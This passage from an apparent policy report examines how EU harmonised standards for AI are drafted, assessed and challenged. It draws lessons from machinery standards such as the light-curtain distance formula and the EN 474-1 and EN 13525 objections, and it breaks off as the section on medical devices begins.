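In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, dated 30 April 2026, Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive, but she considered transparency unresolved. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing approved harmonised standards, but had not decided whether that interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She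 asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. Her reasons, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), were that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjects standards to meaningful review before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

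The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit. It doesn't settle which of the two counts is right. The Commission's standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have enabled stakeholders to take part. The Commission could get better figures by asking them to include membership and attendance by type of employer in those reports.

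### Does the mix of people change the text?

A corporate majority matters much less if a different committee would have written the same clauses. The evidence on whether it would have is thinner than the evidence on membership. Much of it comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews with more than ten people active in the field, several of them anonymous, and concerns two disputes over international standards.

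One dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management that the Commission later ruled unsuitable. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, the international committee that wrote the standard, described a big push from large technology companies to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The experts eventually agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it where necessary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

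The other dispute was about the word "risk". The same expert said the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own opportunities and profit. Nobody challenged the definition in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21.

The ISO definition went unchallenged in SC 42 but met resistance in JTC 21. The committees' membership may explain the difference, since SC 42 is by all accounts more corporate. A vice president of Huawei chairs it, and the stakeholder groups that have seats in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend. But JTC 21 also had a different task. It had to follow the Act's concept of risk, and Commission officials were in the room to point this out. A committee made up entirely of company engineers might have had to drop the ISO definition too, because the Commission would not have cited a standard that used it.

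The 42001 case can also support the opposite conclusion. The companies had a majority and the editor on their side, and they still failed to get the international standard adopted unchanged. The law and the Commission's power to refuse citation seem to have limited what a majority could achieve, at least where the conflict with the Act was clear.

Who sits on a committee probably matters more where the Act gives the drafters little guidance, such as on how robust a system must be. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards that "focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". The expert from SC 42 said that requirements are expensive for industry and that lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC texts to recommendations. If they are right, a committee with a corporate majority would tend to write process requirements.

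However, experts with no commercial interest may propose the same kind of clause. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the standards bodies' role in the AI Act, notes that methods for detecting and reducing bias are far from settled, so consensus among diverging interests may be impossible. An academic who doesn't know the right threshold could reasonably suggest leaving it to the provider, and a company that wants to avoid a threshold could suggest the same. The published clause would read the same either way. To find out which reason prevailed, a researcher would need to compare successive drafts with the comments on them and the commenters' employers, but CEN and CENELEC keep the drafts and comments confidential.

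## Who checks a standard before and after it takes effect?

The European Commission is the main check on a harmonised standard. It assesses the text before citing it, and can later restrict or withdraw the citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects. Courts also have a role, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that cited standards are part of EU law.

### The assessment before citation

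Under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, the Commission and the standards bodies first assess together whether a standard complies with the Commission's request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference "without delay".

In most sectors, outside consultants do the detailed reading, and the consulting firm EY manages them for the Commission. Under CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, a consultant compares the draft with the agreed checklist, normally within 35 days, and reports "compliant", "lack of compliance" or, if the only problem is the date of another standard the draft refers to, "conditional compliance". The assessments take place before the enquiry, during it and before the formal vote, with one last assessment if the draft fails the third.

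A bad report before the formal vote suspends that vote, but one during the enquiry does not delay the members' vote. The committee can correct the text, ask for a review of the report or seek a meeting with the Commission. If the problems remain, it can propose removing the annex that links the standard to the law. The text can then still become an ordinary European standard, but without the presumption of conformity. The October 2025 shortcut for AI standards skips the formal vote, and with it the point at which a bad report would normally stop a draft.

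The consultants may explain their findings to a committee, but they may not help draft the text or advise on how to make it compliant. EY's *The Annex Z* (2024), a set of training slides for drafters, adds that the Commission considers their reports but is not bound by them.

### How often drafts fail

CEN (2025) reports that, on average, 30% of assessments have ended in a "compliant" result. Consultants can assess the same draft up to four times, so the other 70% are not all failed standards. A draft that failed three times and passed on the fourth would have a pass rate of 25% and could still reach the Official Journal. A better measure would be the share of finished standards that the Commission refuses to cite. The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) names "recurrent quality issues in draft standards" as a cause of delay,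 but gives no failure rate.

EY analysed 636 assessment reports from October 2023 to June 2024 to find the most common faults. In 42% of them, Annex Z did not properly match the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. In 28%, the consultants found fault with the tests. In 25%, the annex was too vague or too coarse, and in 16% the drafters had not shown that they considered all the relevant risks.

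A committee can sometimes correct an annex by editing a table. A bad test is a more serious fault, because two laboratories could follow the same clause and disagree about whether a product passes. Machinery accounted for more of EY's assessment requests than any other sector, and electrical equipment came second. It is worrying that faulty tests were still this common when engineers have tested both kinds of product for decades, and JTC 21 has much less experience to draw on.

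CEN and CENELEC have responded by checking drafts themselves before the consultants see them. CEN reports more than 500 such checks and says the quality of drafts has improved.

### How long it takes

The Commission's evaluation found that a harmonised standard takes six years on average, from the preparation of the request to citation. Slides in the Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) break this down and compare it with the period before the Regulation:

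| Stage | Before the Regulation | Evaluated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the request | 0.8–1 year | 1.7 years |
| Standards bodies accept it | 5 months | 1 month |
| Drafting | 2.9–5 years | 3.1 years |
| Standards bodies submit the adopted standard | 5.4 years | 3 months |
| Commission cites it | Not available | 11 months |
| Total | 9.5–11.8 years | 6.1 years |

Almost all the certain improvement in these figures comes from the standards bodies handing over finished standards sooner. Drafting may not have become faster, and the Commission now takes longer to produce a request. Citation remained slow in 2025, when CEN measured an average of more than 300 days between the offer of a standard and its publication in the Official Journal. The Commission is supposed to tell the standards bodies the result of its final assessment within two months and a week, but CEN says it often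 missed this target.

The Commission cited EN 18286, the AI quality management standard, much faster, about four months after the formal vote closed. But this was the first standard for a law whose deadlines lawmakers had already postponed, so the Commission had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital technology industry, blames the Commission for the delays. Its *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024) argues that officials have added controls since 2016 that the Regulation never required, and have sometimes refused texts that had consensus and covered the request. The association wants the Commission to presume that a standard covers the law if the national members vote for it. The Commission would take any concerns to expert groups and the European Parliament, and cite the standard if nobody formally objected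 within three months. Consultants would stop asking whether a text "sufficiently covers the requirement", a test the association considers subjective.

The complaint about missed deadlines is fair, but the proposed remedy goes too far. A vote shows that the national members accept a text, and they may accept it because it requires little of their industries. Someone outside the committee has to compare the text with the law, and that will involve judgement when the legal requirement is as broad as "appropriate" robustness.

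### The Commission's own reviewers for AI

The European Commission decided to use its own staff instead of the consultants to check the AI standards. It told the Ombudsman that two units of its AI Office had the necessary expertise, with support from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They had practised on the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can still call in consultants if it needs them.

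The advantage is that faults should come to light sooner. When the Commission relied on consultants, it often found problems only when it had to reject a text or ask for another revision.

The disadvantage is that some of the people who advise on a standard also review it. One of the two reviewing units supplies five of the seven Commission observers in JTC 21. An official who has told a working group that a clause looks acceptable will find it awkward to reject the clause a few months later. The rules for consultants prevent this by keeping consultants out of the drafting. The Commission is also under pressure to deliver standards before the high-risk requirements apply, which gives its staff a reason to be lenient. The Commission could reduce both concerns by publishing a clause-by-clause assessment of each standard.

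### Objections after citation

Article 11 of the Regulation provides the main check after citation. If a member state or the European Parliament considers that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover, it can raise a formal objection. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it to part of the standard, or withdraw it.

Nobody else can start this procedure. A consumer group, a competitor or a person injured by a product must first persuade a government or the Parliament to act. A market surveillance authority can take action against a single unsafe product, but the standard remains cited and other manufacturers can still rely on it.

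The Commission's evaluation calls the system of formal objections "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". Its summary does not give the number of objections or how many succeeded. A low number could mean that standards are mostly sound, or that governments rarely think an objection is worth the effort.

The slowness also weakens DIGITALEUROPE's case for a lighter check before citation. DIGITALEUROPE argues that strict review is unnecessary because the Commission can withdraw the presumption if a standard turns out to be inadequate. But if withdrawal takes years, products can keep entering the market under the faulty standard.

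Standards can also become outdated, and the evaluation found that most cited harmonised standards are more than five years old. An AI standard that was adequate when written could stop being so, for example because attackers have found a way around its tests. A formal objection is a slow way to deal with this, and even a successful one only removes the old test, so the standards bodies would still have to write a new one.

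### James Elliott: a cited standard is part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided on 27 October 2016, the EU Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards produce legal effects and are part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over defective crushed stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for that material. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts that people had until then regarded such standards as self-regulation beyond the reach of judges. Because of the ruling, national courts can ask the Court of Justice what a clause in a harmonised standard means.

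The ruling also made the Commission's role more important. The Court described the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and its responsibility for confirming that final drafts comply. The Commission told the Ombudsman that Articles 10 and 11 already provided the necessary controls, but it tightened its practice. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who verify standards, and moved citations from the Official Journal's "C" series, for notices, to its "L" series, for legislation.

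DIGITALEUROPE wants to loosen these controls. In its evaluation, the Commission agrees that they have made the process more burdensome and less efficient, but considers them necessary. Letting private bodies draft something that counts as law is much easier to defend if a public authority has really examined the result.

### Public.Resource.Org: the public may read it

If a cited standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it without buying a copy from a standards body. In 2018, the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and finding no overriding public interest in disclosure (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

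The EU's General Court upheld the refusal on 14 July 2021. It accepted that sales were vital to the standards bodies and that free access could endanger the production of new standards. CEN-CENELEC welcomed the judgment in *General Court of EU affirms copyright of harmonized standards* (2021).

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 (C-588/21 P). According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?*, the Court reasoned that harmonised standards should be available free of charge because they form part of EU law. The Court held that, under the EU's rules on access to documents, the public interest in access prevailed over copyright protection, but it did not abolish copyright in standards.

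In practice, a person has to request a standard from the European Commission and then reads it through an online portal. By March 2025 the Commission had received around 350 requests covering about 500 standards. Anyone can now request EN 18286 this way. The Commission does not apply the ruling to drafts.

The Commission has to monitor CEN's work, but for about nine months it lacked its usual electronic access to CEN's documents. CEN reports that this automatic access stopped in May 2024, while the standards bodies considered what the ruling meant for their copyright and that of ISO and IEC. Access resumed in February 2025, but only for published harmonised standards.

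Many European standards reproduce texts from ISO and IEC. On 6 December 2024, the two organisations asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September that granted access to some of these standards, according to the French notice of the case, *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024*. They argue that the Commission should have consulted them, that it never assessed whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and that it failed to consider the effect on international relations, according to the English notice, *Case T-631/24* (2025).

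This dispute has affected the supply of standards. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reported in *Common Specifications* that the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024. The dispute could also keep JTC 21's logging standard, on which ISO and IEC lead, out of the Official Journal even if nobody objects to its content.

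People who can't read a standard have no good way to challenge it. Free access also makes formal objections more useful, because researchers and campaigners can find a weak clause and take it to a government. Standards bodies would lose sales income that helps pay for the secretariats organising the drafting, but public funding could rise to cover the loss.

### Do private bodies exercise public power without enough control?

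The trade union confederation ETUC (2025) describes a system that delegates technical specifications to private organisations in which industry has the main role. The rulings make this more troubling, because if a cited standard is part of EU law, private committees that voters cannot remove are writing law.

KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, takes a more favourable view, saying that a clear line between lawmaking and technical standardisation has proved reliable. The line is clear when lawmakers have settled the policy question and left engineers only the method of measurement, but much less clear when the drafters must decide how robust an AI system has to be.

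Defenders of the system have two main replies: nobody has to use a harmonised standard, and the Commission has the last word.

Using a standard is voluntary in law, but Johansen notes that manufacturers who do not follow one must prove compliance by other, often costly, means. The Court of Justice, in a passage that CEN quotes, called harmonised standards "an essential tool for economic operators". DIGITALEUROPE says that notified bodies usually consult standards as reference documents even when the manufacturer has not applied them in testing.

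If a provider of biometric systems ignores the standards, it needs an outside assessment, while a provider of recruitment software that ignores them mainly loses legal certainty. A large company with its own lawyers and test engineers may accept that loss, but a small one probably can't. The companies that can most easily ignore the standards are therefore the ones that already have the most influence over drafting them.

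Only the provider can choose whether to use the standard. The authorities must apply the presumption even if they think the standard is poor, and a job applicant whom the software rejects has no say. So voluntary use addresses the complaint that private bodies impose rules on companies, but does little to address the complaint that they can weaken the protection of everyone else.

The Commission's final say is a better answer, and the assessment record suggests that it has some effect. Consultants find fault with most of the drafts they review, and industry would be unlikely to complain so much about the assessments if they were a formality. The Commission can also influence a standard early, through how it words its request and what its observers advise.

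But the Commission's power is mainly to refuse a standard. It told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the drafters have followed EU law and the text aligns with the essential requirements. If JTC 21 delivered a robustness standard that let each provider choose its own pass mark, the Commission could reject it or restrict its citation, but could not insert a maximum error rate. A restriction would stop providers from using the weak clause as proof of compliance, but would not give them a better clause to follow.

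Refusing a standard also causes problems for the Commission, because it needs the standards. The Regulation allows it to send requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, and the evaluation found that it lacks alternatives when they fail to deliver on time. With the AI Act's requirements due to apply from December 2027, rejecting a standard could leave companies with nothing to use, so a committee that knows this has less reason to fear rejection.

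The consumer organisation ANEC (2025) wants the Regulation to state that the Commission has final responsibility for a standard's compliance with EU law and fundamental rights. This would clarify who is accountable, but wouldn't give the Commission more power over the text. Some options in the June 2025 slides on revising the Regulation would do more, such as allowing the Commission to procure standards from other sources.

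For AI, the Commission already has an alternative in common specifications, which would let it set the missing error rate itself. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to use them but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Its influence over JTC 21 depends partly on whether the committee believes the Commission would use them, and on whether the Commission has enough technical staff to write them.

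## How well have standards worked for machinery?

The EU's first machinery directive dates from 1989, so engineers have had decades to turn its broad goals into numbers. The current Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, requires makers to protect people from dangerous moving parts. It leaves it to a standard to specify, in millimetres, how far a safety device must be from a press for the press to stop before a worker's hand reaches it.

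### General principles, shared functions and single machines

Machinery standards come in three tiers, called types A, B and C. ISO 12100, the type A standard, contains general principles for all machines. Each type B standard covers one aspect of safety, or one kind of protective device, across many machines. Each type C standard covers a single kind of machine, and its rules take precedence where they differ from the general ones. Among the machinery standards cited in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/377* (2021), the one on minimum gaps to avoid crushing parts of the body is type B, while those for chainsaws and wood chippers are type C.

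Under ISO 12100, the maker defines how people will use the machine and might misuse it, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and severe each injury would be. If a risk is too high, the maker must first try to design the hazard out, then add guards or protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The maker repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

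This is mostly a process requirement, and it does poorly on the four questions. Two competent engineers can follow every step and still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. An outsider can check the order of the steps but has no conclusive test of the result. The Commission allows for this weakness in its lists of machinery standards, where it explains that a type A standard alone does not give a full presumption of conformity. A type B standard gives it only if a type C standard or the maker's risk assessment shows that the type B solution suits the machine. The system therefore relies on the lower tiers for most of its precision.

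### How far away must a light curtain stand?

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a machine. If a hand breaks a beam, the machine stops, but stopping takes time and the hand keeps moving. ISO 13855, a type B standard, gives the distance that the curtain must stand from the danger. Its traditional formula is:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the beam is broken to when the dangerous movement stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach between the beams before the curtain detects it. The 2024 edition splits C into two terms: a reaching distance, D_DS, and a supplementary distance, Z, for factors such as measurement uncertainty.

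Suppose a curtain takes 0.02 seconds to react, the control system takes 0.03 seconds and the press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, so T is 0.30 seconds. The curtain has a resolution of 30 mm, meaning it reliably detects objects at least that thick. For curtains with a resolution of up to 40 mm, the reaching distance is 8 × (resolution − 14), which here is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm.

The engineer starts with a hand speed of 2,000 mm per second:

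S = 2,000 × 0.30 + 128 = 728 mm

Because the result is above 500 mm, the engineer may repeat the calculation with a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second, as long as the final distance is not less than 500 mm:

S = 1,600 × 0.30 + 128 = 608 mm

If no supplementary distance is needed, the curtain must stand at least 608 mm from the danger. If the brake wears and the press takes 0.1 seconds longer to stop, the minimum distance rises to 768 mm.

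This requirement does well on all four questions. It leaves the engineer little room for choice once the stopping time and the curtain's resolution are known. An inspector can measure the stopping time with an instrument and the distance with a tape measure. The formula is based on how the accident physically happens, although a person who lunges faster than the assumed speed could still reach the danger. Failing the requirement can be expensive, because hand-fed metal presses need an outside examination unless the maker has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements.

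### How often may a safety function fail?

A light curtain at the right distance is useless if a faulty relay keeps the press running. ISO 13849-1, another type B standard, covers the reliability of the control system that performs a safety function. It defines five performance levels, each corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working when needed.

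| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the band's worst end |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |

The times assume that the machine runs day and night. The designer chooses the level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it, then calculates whether the proposed circuit reaches that level. For example, a single channel whose parts fail dangerously once in 30 years on average has a rate of 1 ÷ (30 × 8,760), or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is level b. With the same parts, adding a second channel and monitoring to detect a failure in either channel can raise the circuit to level d.

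Choosing the level involves judgement, because engineers can disagree about whether a worker would have time to jump clear. Type C standards often remove that choice by fixing the level for a particular machine. Verification is harder than for the light curtain, because testing the failure rate directly would mean running a press for 1,142 years. But an outsider can recalculate the rate from the component data and disconnect a wire to check that the machine still stops.

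The biggest limitation of the calculation is that it concerns random hardware failures. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so ISO 13849-1 handles software mainly through requirements for how it is specified, reviewed and tested. The standard is one of the most quantitative for machinery, but its numbers are least helpful for software, the part of a machine that most resembles an AI system.

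### How hard may a robot touch a person?

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence, and some may touch them in normal use. In 2016, a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066 set limits on the force and pressure of that contact. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, incorporated those limits. A robot that traps a person's hand may press with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object. The limit for the face is 65 newtons. For a brief impact after which the person can move away, the limits are twice as high for most of the body, but not for the head.

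The pressure limits come largely from research at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally starts before injury, so the limits include a margin of safety. But healthy adults may not represent everyone who works near a robot. A force limit also offers little protection if the robot is holding a knife.

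A tester can place a force gauge with a spring where the robot might hit someone, run the programmed movement, and compare the reading with the limit. This makes the test reproducible, but the company that installs the robot decides which contacts are likely enough to test. Until 2025 the limits were in a technical specification, which gives no presumption of conformity, so they had less legal weight than their precision suggests.

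### EN 474-1: the worker whom the driver could not see

The driver of an excavator or loader cannot see all the ground around it. Clause 5.8.1 of EN 474-1, the general standard for earth-moving machinery, addressed this by referring to a test in another standard, ISO 5006. According to *What to do with the restriction of harmonised standard EN 474-1* (2016), a position paper from CECE, the European construction equipment manufacturers' association, part of the test checked that the driver could see an object 1.5 m high standing 1 m from the machine. A machine could therefore pass even if its driver could not see a worker kneeling in the same spot.

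The challenge to EN 474-1 began with a private citizen from Germany, according to the trade magazine iVT International. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015) describes two petitions to the European Parliament in which this person blamed fatal accidents in Germany on poor visibility from the driver's seat of machines that followed the standard. BauPortal's *EU-Beschluss* (2015), an article by an engineer at the German construction industry's accident insurer, includes a recommendation that describes hitting, running over or swinging into people as the biggest accident problem with these machines.

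The Commission notified a formal objection on 27 March 2014 (CECE, 2017). It decided on 7 January 2015 that machines built to the standard did not give drivers enough visibility to work without risk to themselves or others. From 28 January, clause 5.8.1 no longer gave a presumption of conformity. *Earth Moving Machinery*, a notice from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, lists "an unacceptable number of accidents related to visibility" among the Commission's reasons.

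National authorities recommended reducing the test object from 1.5 m to 1 m where necessary and preferring direct vision over mirrors and cameras. They also said that drivers should not have to turn round to see a mirror or screen, or look into one mirror to see another, and that moving parts such as the boom should not block these aids.

CECE argued that the restriction did not mean existing machines were dangerous. It pointed out that no market surveillance authority had acted against an earth-moving machine over visibility, and that many manufacturers already exceeded the standard's minimum. The lack of enforcement is weak evidence of safety, though, because the presumption of conformity made it harder for the authorities to act, and those authorities had supported the changes to the test.

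BauPortal expected a solution to take about a year. ISO published a new version of its visibility test in 2017. According to CECE's *Operators field of view*, the new version successfully addressed all five recommendations. CEN revised EN 474-1 in 2018, but the European Commission found that the new version still failed when combined with the standard for hydraulic excavators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) still contained the restriction for excavators, along with a second one for quick couplers, the devices that attach tools such as buckets to an excavator's arm. The standard had not required a system to warn the driver of an incorrectly attached tool.

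The coupler problem had also come to light after an accident, in Tübingen. An expert who investigated it at first blamed the excavator driver's negligence, but market surveillance officials in Baden-Württemberg concluded that the coupler had contributed. It complied with EN 474-1 but not with the Machinery Directive. If the officials had treated compliance with the standard as sufficient, the driver alone would have taken the blame.

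The Commission cited a new version of the EN 474 series without restrictions on 2 August 2023, according to *The harmonised standard list for the EU Machinery Directive is updated* by CEA, a British trade association for construction equipment. This was more than nine years after the formal objection. New machines could improve sooner, because after January 2015 makers had to assess visibility against the law itself. But the restriction did not apply to machines already sold. The German insurers' committee advised employers to check whether drivers could see someone kneeling a metre away, and to fit cameras or mirrors if not.

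### EN 13525: the stop bar that victims could not reach

Workers feed branches by hand into a wood chipper's chute, where rollers pull the branches towards the blades. EN 13525, the standard for these machines, required a bar that stops the rollers when pushed. Stopping them could take no more than 150 newtons of force on the bar's horizontal part, and no more than 200 newtons along three quarters of each vertical part. Anyone with a force gauge can check whether a machine meets these limits.

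The French Ministry of Agriculture's *Directive on the safety of in-service wood chippers* (2016) describes how wood chippers nevertheless injured and killed people. Some victims climbed into the chute to clear it or push material towards the rollers, which caught a hand or foot. In other cases a branch snagged a worker's glove or clothing and pulled the worker in. In every case, either the victim could not operate the protective devices or the devices did not work.

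France formally objected to the standard in July 2012, partly because it had struggled to get it changed. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2014), France argued that the standard did not properly consider an operator who is pulled in and can't reach the emergency stop. The Commission withdrew the standard's citation completely on 17 December 2014, noting that fatal accidents had already happened. It cited a replacement, EN 13525:2020, on 3 March 2021, more than eight and a half years after France objected.

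France dealt with the several thousand chippers already in use before the replacement was ready. In August 2016 it ordered employers to make unsafe machines safe within 18 months, and the most dangerous ones within 12. These included machines with chutes so low or shallow that an operator could easily reach the rollers, and machines with a stop bar too far back for a trapped person's body to push. Inspectors kept using the old limits of 150 and 200 newtons. The accidents had exposed more problems with the bar's position and the chute's dimensions than with the force.

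Both standards would have done well on the first two questions, because their clauses were clear and an outsider could test them. They failed on the third because the visibility test used an object taller than a kneeling worker, and the stop-bar test did not reproduce the position of someone being dragged into the machine. A precise standard can still be dangerous, but its precision makes mistakes easier to find and correct. The authorities could ask for a 1 m object instead of a 1.5 m one, but they would have had no number to challenge if the standard had only told manufacturers to "consider visibility".

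### Later objections

Formal objections have not become faster to resolve. Germany challenged EN 50434, the standard for electric garden shredders, on 24 May 2023, arguing that it did not address the risk of the machine throwing branches back out. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/80* (2026), an expert group discussed the objection at four meetings before the Commission restricted the standard on 12 January 2026. The restriction covers machines whose shredding parts can turn faster than 300 times a minute.

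| Standard | Formal objection | Commission's decision | Citation without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 13525, wood chippers | July 2012 | December 2014 | March 2021 |
| EN 474-1, visibility | March 2014 | January 2015 | August 2023 |
| EN 50434, garden shredders | May 2023 | January 2026 | None by March 2026 |

The Commission can also find faults in standards that it has already approved. In April 2022 it cited EN 1501-5, which covers the lifting devices on refuse trucks, after concluding that the standard met the legal requirements. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/546* (2026) reversed that judgement for three requirements. Among other faults missed in the assessment before citation, the standard did not ensure workers were protected from being caught by the lifting mechanism, particularly in automatic mode, during the ordinary task of clearing up spilt rubbish.

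The same decision restricted EN 474-1 again, this time to help manufacturers. The standard required load tests at 110% and 125% of certain loads, but some machines are designed so that they cannot lift that much. The Commission changed the wording so that these machines can be tested at the highest load they can reach, as long as it is at least 100%.

These restrictions are rare. The March 2026 decision includes 14 restricted entries in a part of the machinery list where entry numbers reach at least 681, so about 2% are restricted. This suggests most cited machinery standards have no fault serious enough for the Commission to act on. But 2% is not a reliable failure rate, because some faults remain undiscovered or unchallenged.

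Stricter checks can also delay improvements. CECE (2025) complained that problems with the Commission's assessment process had prevented a working group from advancing an amendment meant to resolve safety issues in the EN 474 series. This is the manufacturers' account, and the assessors may have had good reasons. But if an amendment would fix a real fault, people remain exposed to that fault while the assessors and the committee argue about the text.

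### Have the standards reduced injuries?

Fatal accidents at work in the EU fell by about 70% between 1994 and 2018, according to the Commission's 2021 strategy on health and safety at work. Harmonised machinery standards spread during this period and probably contributed at least a little to the fall. A light curtain at the correct distance from a press stops the press before a hand reaches it, and the same design works in every factory that uses it.

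The overall decline is still poor evidence of how much the standards achieved. The strategy also attributes the decline to deindustrialisation and better medical care. When a factory closes and its workers move to office jobs, injuries fall even if no machine becomes safer. Better surgery reduces deaths even if accidents are just as common. Labour inspectors also enforce employers' separate legal duties to train workers and maintain equipment, which may have prevented some accidents.

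The figures also cover all fatal accidents at work, including falls and road crashes that have little to do with machine design. EU accident statistics record the kind of object involved, but not whether a machine met a particular standard. Factories and building firms keep machines for many years, so a new standard takes a long time to affect most of the machines in use.

The Commission's 2018 evaluation of the Machinery Directive found it broadly effective and still relevant. But when the Commission proposed a replacement in 2021, it listed several weaknesses, including insufficient coverage of risks from new technologies. An evaluation of the whole law can't separate the effect of the standards from the effects of enforcement, liability and the essential requirements.

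A better study would compare accidents per hour of use for similar machines built before and after a change in a standard. Wood chippers would be a good subject, because the Commission withdrew one standard in 2014 and cited another in 2021. Researchers would have to account for the French retrofits, which made many older machines safer. Without such studies, the best evidence that the standards work comes from engineering, which often shows directly how a requirement prevents an injury. The accidents that led to objections are the best evidence of where the requirements failed to do so.

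### Safety functions that learn

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One example is a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes too close.

The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the system's behaviour evolves. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. These essential requirements set clear goals, but they don't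 include a test for whether a camera system recognises people reliably enough.

A notified body must always assess these safety functions, even if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. The maker of a metal press, or the provider of a biometric system under the AI Act, can avoid the outside check by applying such standards. The stricter rule is sensible while there is little experience with the technology. A vague standard would also do less damage here, because an independent examiner would still have to look at the product.

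The words "self-evolving" leave some doubt about whether the category includes models that a company trains in advance and then freezes. These models are built with machine learning, but their behaviour does not evolve after the machine goes on sale. If they fall outside the category, some makers of AI person detectors will not face the compulsory check, even though a frozen model can also fail to recognise a kneeling worker.

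The 2026 amendments moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's Annex I that already included cars and aircraft. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the Act's classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and some provisions that link the Act to other laws apply to these products. The detailed requirements will apply to machinery once the Commission has added them to the Machinery Regulation.

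The classification depends partly on what the provider intends the AI to do. The European Parliament and Council say that AI performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that stops an excavator when someone walks behind it would count, while software that plans an efficient digging route would count only if its failure could endanger someone.

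Manufacturers gain from having one main law to follow, and machinery experts can fit the AI requirements to hazards they already understand. But the protection now depends on how faithfully the Commission carries over the Act's requirements. The amended Act also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the Act and the product laws, which could eventually produce type C standards for machines with AI.

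The machinery committees have not yet filled that gap for construction sites. CEN's *EN 474-1:2022/prA1*, a draft amendment to the general standard for earth-moving machines, adds a sentence to the standard's scope: "This document does not deal with autonomous mobile machinery."

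## How well have standards worked for medical devices?

Most of the machines in the last section injured people instantly, and investigators could usually see how. A hip implant may take years to fail, and the result depends on how the surgeon places it and on the patient's anatomy, as well as on the design. Medical device standards therefore rely more on the maker's own procedures.

The EU's first medical device directives date from the early 1990s. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation replaced two of them on 26 May 2021. Like the directives, it sets essential requirements in law and leaves the detail to standards. But a notified body, which is an outside assessor, must assess all but the least risky devices, whichever standards the maker applies.

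### What the main standards fix

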